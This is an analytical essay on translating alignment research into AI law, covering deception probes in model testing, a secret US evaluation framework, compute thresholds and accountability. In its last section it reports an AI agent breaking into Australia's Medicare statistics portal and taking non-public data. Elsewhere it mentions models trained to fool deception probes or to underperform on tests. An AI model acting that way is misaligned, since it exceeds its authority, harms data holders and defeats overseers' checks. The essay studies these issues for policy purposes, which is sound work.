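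Seth and Sankarapu want testers to supplement behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. In work they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a voluntary pilot in which an independent tester would try to reproduce three kinds of internal evidence in a secure computing environment. The tester would judge the results against thresholds fixed in advance and publish the outcome even if the reproduction failed.

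Probes could give false confidence too. If only ten of 10,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with those error rates would flag about ten deceptive responses and 100 honest ones. A developer might also train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. They rely on agreement between the three kinds of evidence to reduce that risk, and say that if the pilot fails, governments should demand less ambitious claims. That recommendation would be useful to lawmakers whatever the pilot's outcome.

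### A testing framework that scholars cannot read

In the United States, researchers cannot compare the conditions with the government's methods. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

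The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", who may receive them before the public does. Press reports often describe this instead as access for up to 30 days before public release. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

Officials completed the framework around the end of July and showed it to companies on August 4, but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies attended the meeting. Forlini could not establish whether the government withheld the framework for national security, to avoid outside advice, or for another reason.

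Outsiders know about the framework's content mainly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner.

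The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Semafor reported that month that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also urged the White House to publish the framework. On October 30, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the two sides had reached an agreement about the request in September.

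The government now also publishes less about its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, used to release reports on the models it reviewed. Officials told it to pause the reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources.

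Some secrecy is justified, because if the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train models on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials. But the government could still disclose how many attempts a model gets, whether testers may fine-tune it, and how they check for deception, just as an examination board can publish its syllabus and marking rules without revealing next year's questions. Researchers could then criticise the method without seeing the tasks.

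For now, a governance scholar can cite the order, the index and the leaks, but not the procedure. An alignment researcher who has found a better way to elicit cyber abilities cannot tell whether the government already uses it. The order allows agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", so some may know more than they can publish. Secrecy, rather than either community's reading habits, therefore explains the missing citations to the framework.

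More testing is planned outside the framework. In September, six companies signed a voluntary commitment that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

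### Whether the losses mattered

In the EU, the omissions from Article 55 probably did little harm. The Code appeared in July 2025 and the duty began to apply in August, so providers never had to rely on the Act's wording alone. The omissions could still affect a provider that chooses another way to comply, or an outside tester who receives too little access. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to show how it will handle either case.

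California's rule would be stronger with a standard for elicitation or a requirement for outside verification. Ignorance of the research does not explain this weakness, because California lawmakers had already passed SB 1047, which included third-party checks. The governor vetoed it after a public dispute, and lawmakers then chose a law that relied on disclosure. If alignment researchers and lawyers had been better acquainted, the law might have gained a sentence on elicitation, but that would not have settled the political dispute.

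The US framework could have larger effects. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned. If officials base similar decisions on classified tests, a weak method could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through. Outside researchers would have little chance of noticing the mistake, even if alignment and governance scholars worked closely together.

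Construct validity is the clearest case of one field neglecting a useful idea that another already had. Psychologists were writing about it in the 1950s, but many benchmark designers still do not define their central concept. A rule based on such a benchmark could restrict the wrong model, as in the invented cyberattack test. However, neither Wallach and colleagues nor Bean and colleagues identify a real model that a company or regulator wrongly approved or held back because of a poorly designed test.

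## Compute thresholds: from a research proxy to a line in law

A law that requires tests must also specify which models to test. The EU, California and New York do this mainly with compute thresholds, which apply a rule to a model or its developer when training uses more than a set amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Machine-learning researchers began counting FLOP to predict how well models would perform. Governance scholars then proposed using the count to pick out models for scrutiny, and lawmakers wrote fixed numbers into law. Most of the technical work behind the thresholds concerns how models scale rather than alignment, so they are better evidence of how machine-learning research in general reaches law than of how alignment research does.

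### Why computation came to stand for capability

A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls when a developer gives the model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training text. Around 2020, researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows, and they called this pattern a scaling law. Companies could then train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one.

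The usual estimate of training computation is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust that parameter. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than half the American threshold of 10²⁶.

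A second method estimates compute from the hardware. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. At that speed, the Llama run would take 13 million chip-hours, or 55 days on 10,000 chips. A cloud company could check this figure against its own records without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to verify what developers declare.

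Developers can therefore estimate the total compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Cost also rises with compute. Assuming $2 per chip-hour and an extra 50% for failed runs, Clark estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $10 million in early 2024 and 10²⁶ FLOP about $104 million.

### How the numbers became law

Few scholars had argued for compute thresholds when governments adopted them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) names four papers that argued for them, two from 2023 and two from 2024, and Heim co-wrote three of the four.

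President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report how they protected it from theft, and to share the results of adversarial tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, so in practice the Order concerned future systems.

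EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption triggers the testing duties in Article 55. By mid-2024, a handful of models had probably exceeded this threshold, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

Little is on record about why either government chose its threshold. According to a news report, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission told journalists that the aim was to capture the frontier models of the day, and that lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would cover GPT-4 or Gemini. The Commission's research centre had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began a dedicated study of the technical questions in this chapter only after the political agreement. It then ran a panel of 15 outside experts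 from September 2024 to June 2025.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in any policy that used them. She thinks the American Order probably influenced the European debate but says the rapid spread of thresholds is very hard to trace, so the link between the two numbers remains an informed guess.

Researchers had no agreed threshold to offer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify thresholds, and the level above which they would ban training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

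President Trump revoked the Order in January 2025, but state laws still use its compute threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The governor had vetoed the earlier SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, but a year later he signed SB 53 with the same compute threshold. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

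At the federal level, the executive order of June 2026 selects models by their cyber abilities instead of by training compute. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that judges and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even where no law sets a threshold, so it could still matter in an American court.

The Commission added a second European threshold in July 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the 6ND formula, a model with one billion parameters would reach this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the working paper for public consultation had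 proposed 10²² FLOP months earlier.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for a limited purpose. They argue that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and each step depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. That is enough to sort models roughly, but too weak to decide what a developer may do with a particular model.

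They still prefer computation as an initial filter. It is easy to calculate and available before training, and outsiders can verify it without learning trade secrets. A developer who evades a threshold by using less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model. More computation also costs more, so a threshold spares students and small firms. Tests of capability track risk more closely, but they come later and cost more, and a developer can choose the tests or train a model to do badly on them.

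Heim and Koessler derive a two-stage procedure from this. A company that crosses the threshold should first notify the regulator and examine its model, and the safeguards required should then depend on the results. The regulator may demand a few precautions from the start, such as protection against theft, but should let the company drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Rules on issues such as discrimination, copyright and liability should not depend on computation. Heim and Koessler compare the idea with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, because a platform of that size warrants scrutiny even if it may prove harmless.

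The laws mostly used compute thresholds for this limited purpose. Biden's Order required reports. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to reduce risks as well as assess them, but a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. In SB 53, the threshold helps determine which developers must have a safety framework, but not what the framework must contain.

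Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total and that scaling laws do not cover it. Lawmakers did not follow this recommendation. A recital in the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm reinforces whatever worked.

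The broader count is a better measure now that reinforcement learning has become a major source of new abilities. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, advised the EU to count by default all computation that contributes directly to the final model. They added that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

### The case that computation tracks risk poorly

Hooker doubts that computation is a good enough measure even for sorting models. Her first argument is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes these gains to better data and training methods, and to techniques that let small models learn from larger ones.

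These comparisons concern size, but a small model can use more computation than a large one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³. Developers used far more text to train the small models of 2024 than to train their predecessors, so some of the gain on the leaderboard came from computation. Studies that compare models at equal computation support Hooker's conclusion better than the leaderboard does.

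Her second argument is that scaling laws forecast loss, but many specific abilities appear irregularly as models grow. Researchers also often fit the curves to fewer than 100 models. A regulator therefore cannot use scaling laws to set a threshold at the point where models begin to help with biological weapons. For example, xTrimoPGLM exceeded the Order's biological threshold sixfold without clearly presenting more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

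Hooker also argues that the laws do not specify what to count. Two models with the same FLOP total fall into the same category even if only one of them has had safety training. A product may combine several models that each fall below the threshold. A "mixture of experts" network uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it is unclear how many to count.

The compute estimate for DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, depends heavily on which parameters are counted. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all the parameters are counted, six times the EU threshold, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ if only the active ones are, a third of the threshold. The lower figure is correct because inactive parameters perform no operations. V3 therefore fell below the threshold for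 the presumption of systemic risk even though it rivalled the leading American systems of its day, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

As a remedy, Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines several risk-related measures, and scrutinise the top 5% to 10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises as incomes do. Regulators could rank biological models separately from general ones.

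Heim and Koessler reply that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds can do and misdescribes the existing rules. They have a point, since both the Order and the AI Act provided for updates and used the threshold mainly to start an examination. But this does not explain why the EU's threshold should be 10²⁵ rather than, say, 3 × 10²⁴, which would have covered DeepSeek's model. Heim and Koessler themselves describe the right level as highly uncertain.

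The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If developers released 200 models a year, that would be the top 5% to 10%, the share Hooker proposed. The remaining disagreement is about legal certainty. A company can calculate its own FLOP total before it reserves any chips, but its rank depends on models its competitors have yet to release. An article from the law firm Cravath accepts the need for a bright line, on the grounds that a vaguer test with several parts would discourage innovation, but asks lawmakers to choose the metric more carefully.

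The two sides in this dispute knew each other's work. Hooker, a computer scientist, cites Heim's research and thanks both Heim and Anderljung for comments on her draft, and Heim and Koessler respond to her by name. Both sides also reached policymakers. Hooker's employer at the time, the AI company Cohere, turned her essay into a primer for officials, *The Limits of Thresholds*, and Heim later advised the Commission. But the two papers appeared in 2024, after both governments had chosen their thresholds.

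### How a fixed line ages

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates, from more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, after three halvings. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years.

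SB 53 took effect 26 months after Biden signed the Order and uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. On the central estimate, a developer could by then match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from October 2023 using about 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold therefore exempted models trained roughly ten times as efficiently as those the same threshold would have exempted in 2023.

The estimate is based on how well models predict two standard collections of text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may have fallen at a different rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, so the compute needed for the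 same performance halved every 13 months. This is slower than the earlier estimate, but it would still make a fixed threshold more than three times as lenient after two years.

Developers can also devote computation to running a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or choosing the best of several answers. Hooker cites an estimate that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. A twentyfold gain would exceed the safety margin of about a factor of ten that Heim and Koessler suggested. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts training thresholds as a way to screen models early, but finds that they do not govern what happens after training.

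Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is another way around the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation could keep capable models below them. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter Llama model writes two trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text adds only about 10²³. Even if the developer counts both, as the AI Act's recital suggests, the total is about 1.7 × 10²⁴, which excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

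All of this makes a fixed threshold too lenient on the models below it, but the threshold also covers more and more models as the largest training runs grow and chips become cheaper. Clark predicted in March 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A regulator that wanted to examine the 10 or 20 most advanced models would then have several times that number on its list, and many would be ordinary by then.

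### Loss as an alternative

If computation measures capability only indirectly, a regulator might instead measure a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this as a basis for shared safety standards among developers. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the article includes the company's own loss figures.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's tests of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

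The loss figures alone cannot show that the eight-month halving time has shrunk to about one month, because loss depends on how much computation a developer uses as well as on how efficiently. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power within a few months. On that view, the break is a one-time catch-up. But to the extent that efficiency drove it, models are improving in a way that a FLOP threshold does not measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar argument for using loss rather than computation to guide the pace of AI development.

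Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a measure of capability. A limit on pretraining loss would treat the two models alike and give developers a reason to use more reinforcement learning.

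Loss would also lack most of the features that made FLOP attractive for use in a statute. Companies would have to agree on a common test text, keep it out of their training data and let an outsider check the result. Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. These obstacles matter less for a voluntary agreement among a few laboratories, which is what Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing.

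### Who can move the number

Heim and Koessler made regular revision a condition of using thresholds at all. The rules differ in how they provide for it.

| Rule | Line | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Secretary of Commerce, regularly | Revoked after 15 months with the number unchanged |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission, by delegated act | No commitment to an update by April 2026 |
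| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Commission, by issuing new guidelines | Draft line of 10²² raised tenfold before adoption |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency | First advice due by January 1, 2027 |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend technical parts of a law without a new statute, though the European Parliament and the member states can block it. The Commission has long known that the threshold needs attention. In 2025, its spokesperson told Out-Law, a law firm's news service, that many models were probably above the threshold, that DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less computation, and that the threshold should change over time. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that experts and EU governments had urged an update.

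The spokesperson's first two observations imply opposite changes to the threshold, which may help explain the delay. The EU would have had to lower it to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026 to keep covering the abilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, assuming the compute needed for them halved every eight months. Covering only models near the frontier would have required raising it to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times the lower figure, assuming the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year.

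The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the compute threshold should rise with the frontier, but it also tells the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which suggests that the threshold should fall. Alignment researchers could help estimate which models are dangerous, but whether the EU wants to watch the most advanced models or every model with certain abilities is a political choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explicitly chooses the most advanced models, defining frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of capability. It gives pretraining computation as an example of a proxy that can go wrong.

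In Europe, the threshold therefore works as a boundary object. Engineers can use it to plan training runs and lawyers can use it to advise clients, even if they disagree about how dangerous a model is. The Act also adopted the researchers' main conditions, since crossing the threshold creates a presumption that providers can contest, and the Commission can change the threshold. But the threshold needs updating, and the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warned that it may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Until the Commission changes it, the stricter duties apply to models like DeepSeek's V3 only if officials designate them individually.

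California's law is closer to a translation failure. The legislature adopted a compute threshold from 2023 without giving developers a way to contest it or an agency the power to change it. The revenue test limits the harm from a threshold that covers too many models, because small companies escape the main duties. But the developer of a capable model below the threshold owes the state no safety framework, however large its revenue.

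## Accountability: a concept from law and political theory in AI research

In political theory, accountability usually means that someone has to answer questions about what they do. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, but a company can publish one without having to answer questions about it. AI researchers often use the word "accountability" for a feature of software.

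### Bovens's definition

An influential definition comes from the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He wanted to establish whether European Union bodies were accountable, but people used the word to mean transparency, efficiency, integrity and good government in general. He therefore defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

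The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior. Some forums have delegated power to the actor, as parliament does to a minister, but others, such as courts, have not. The actor must explain its own conduct to the forum, so publicity and general information do not count. This obligation may be legal or informal, as long as the actor feels bound by it.

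Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, though they need not occur, because an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. They can be as light as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot fine an agency can expose its mistakes, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

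Transparency alone fails this test because no particular body has to examine what the actor discloses. Consultation also falls short, since people give their views before a decision and accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens was writing about public authorities, for which constitutions settle much of who answers to whom. An AI company has customers, investors, regulators and people its products may harm, and it is often unclear which of them can demand an explanation.

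### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revised these barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

She called one barrier "many hands", meaning that so many people and companies contribute to a system that nobody is clearly at fault. Machine learning makes this worse because developers often build on general-purpose models from other companies, and many people contributed to those models too. A bias may enter with the training data and grow when somebody else chooses between several trained versions of the model.

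Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards for which no one is to blame. This excuse has become more plausible because even a carefully built statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it examined 10,000 patients, it would misclassify about 600, and the developer could say that the system was as accurate as promised. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough, and each of those 600 patients could reasonably ask who decided and why.

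People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues think that describing systems as intelligent makes it more tempting to blame them. They also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because an algorithm cannot bear moral responsibility.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service. Some refuse to give independent auditors access, citing trade secrecy, and some manufacturers blame the user when an automated product fails.

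Cooper and colleagues combine the barriers with Bovens's definition by asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They argue that people whose faulty actions contributed to a harm are candidates for the actor, and that people who suffered it, or their representatives, belong in the forum. They recommend audits at every stage of development, and strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody can prove fault.

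Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether these remedies work. Their most encouraging example is fairness research. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to correct discrimination, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or a statistical inevitability.

### What computer scientists turned into tools

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six co-authors from computer science and law argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker accountable. They propose "procedural regularity" instead, meaning that the decision-maker can prove it applied the same announced rules to everyone.

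Suppose a housing agency allocates 100 flats among 1,000 applicants by a points system, with a random draw to break ties. Before the allocation, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rules, a string of characters that hides the rules but prevents the agency from changing them later. After the allocation, the agency gives each applicant a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result follows from those rules without revealing them or anyone else's data. A court could order the agency to reveal the rules. The agency could still cheat by trying different random draws until a friend won, so some of the randomness must come from a source it does not control.

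The proof would show that the agency followed its rules, but not that the rules were fair, so a points system that excluded single parents would pass. Cooper and colleagues' objection to "accountable algorithms" therefore applies better to the title than to the method, since the method can help a court question the agency.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems. Internal auditors first define the scope of the audit and map who is involved in the product. They then collect documents such as model cards, test the system, and consider before launch whether its risks are acceptable. The procedure borrows from industries with a longer history of auditing, including aerospace and medical devices, where engineers list the ways a component could fail and rank the failures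 by likelihood and severity.

Internal auditors can see code and data that outsiders cannot, and can raise a problem before anyone is harmed. But they work for the company they audit. In Bovens's terms, the forum is part of the actor, and management decides whether an unfavorable report has consequences. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal audits cannot replace external ones.

The table shows how far such tools can replace parts of Bovens's definition.

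| Part of the definition | Technical tools that help | What the tools cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Logs that show who trained, changed or ran a model | A rule on who must answer |
| Forum | None | A body with the authority to ask |
| Explanation | Model cards, audit reports, cryptographic proofs | Reasons why the conduct was acceptable |
| Questioning | Access for auditors, records that let them repeat a run | A right to that access |
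| Judgement | Tests against a stated standard | The choice of standard |
| Consequences | Means of restricting or withdrawing a model | Fines, damages, dismissals |

Computer scientists mostly built tools for explanation and questioning, which depend on records. This was sensible, because a court can do little with a system that kept no logs. A translation failure occurs when people call a system accountable because it has logs, even though nobody has the right to read them. None of this work identifies a rule or decision that went wrong for that reason, so the failure has so far been only in wording.

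### Accountability and scalable oversight in alignment research

Alignment researchers have focused on a related problem, scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Suppose a model writes 50,000 lines of code for a hospital's record system. No reviewer can read all of it closely, so a second model points out suspicious passages and explains them, and the reviewer decides whether to accept the code.

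If the reviewer accepts the code and the hospital then loses patients' records, the hospital will want to know why the developer thought the code was safe and who will pay. A better second model might have prevented the loss, but it can't answer these questions of accountability.

Oversight during training superficially resembles accountability as Bovens defines it. An overseer questions a model and judges its answers, and the judgement changes the model. But the developer acts as the forum, and the arrangement gives no one a way to question the developer.

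Google DeepMind's 2025 research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, concentrates on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment. They include "amplified oversight", its name for scalable oversight, as well as monitoring and access controls, which should limit the harm if a model is misaligned anyway. These methods help a company control its model, but they do not give an outside body the power to question the company.

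*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which researchers from several countries wrote after a conference, treats better tracking and logging of AI systems as support for accountability. Computer scientists had already built tools for this part of the concept. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues first posted in 2023 and later updated, goes further by including governance in alignment, and it discusses the roles of governments, companies and outside auditors.

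Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses accountability in a different sense. It describes how the company wants the models to behave, including that when someone seeks power, Claude should consider whether that power would remain subject to checks such as courts and elections. This is close to Bovens's meaning, with the person seeking power as the actor. The constitution also bases Anthropic's authority over Claude on the company's responsibility for it under current laws and norms, though Bovens would ask which forum the company answers to.

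These four documents are prominent but not a representative sample. They suggest that alignment researchers know the concept of accountability and mostly use the parts that concern information.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

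Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
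| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies know | 92 |

The actor is OpenAI, which built and ran the agent. The prime minister's office used the phrase "rogue AI agent", which makes it easy to blame the software. This is the scapegoat barrier, although the government also criticized the company.

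The forum is harder to identify. OpenAI wrote to an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours. A week later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was in effect the forum. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

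OpenAI's first account described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had found and used. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The government instead described "mis-aligned activity" that resulted in a cyber incident, in the *Terms of Reference* for a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The choice of words affects who has to explain. Someone who reports a vulnerability is usually helping the system's owner, while someone whose agent has broken into the system owes the owner an explanation. The email did disclose what the model had done, but its subject and the inbox it was sent to were better suited to an outsider's vulnerability report than to an admission of a break-in.

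Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The known consequences for the company have so far been mainly political. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further incidents (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*). *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions a possible response by law enforcement.

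Bovens accepts informal consequences, so this may count as weak accountability. The obligation is the weakest part, because Australia had no reporting duty specifically for AI incidents and OpenAI largely chose when to write, to whom and in what terms. The official review could not fill this gap because it examined the government's preparation and response, not OpenAI's conduct, though it did consider what AI companies should have to report in future.

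The Australian government was held to a stricter standard than the company. A senator asked for the correspondence, a minister had to produce it, and the public learned that nine of the 92 days had passed inside the government. In that relationship, the minister was the actor and parliament was the forum.

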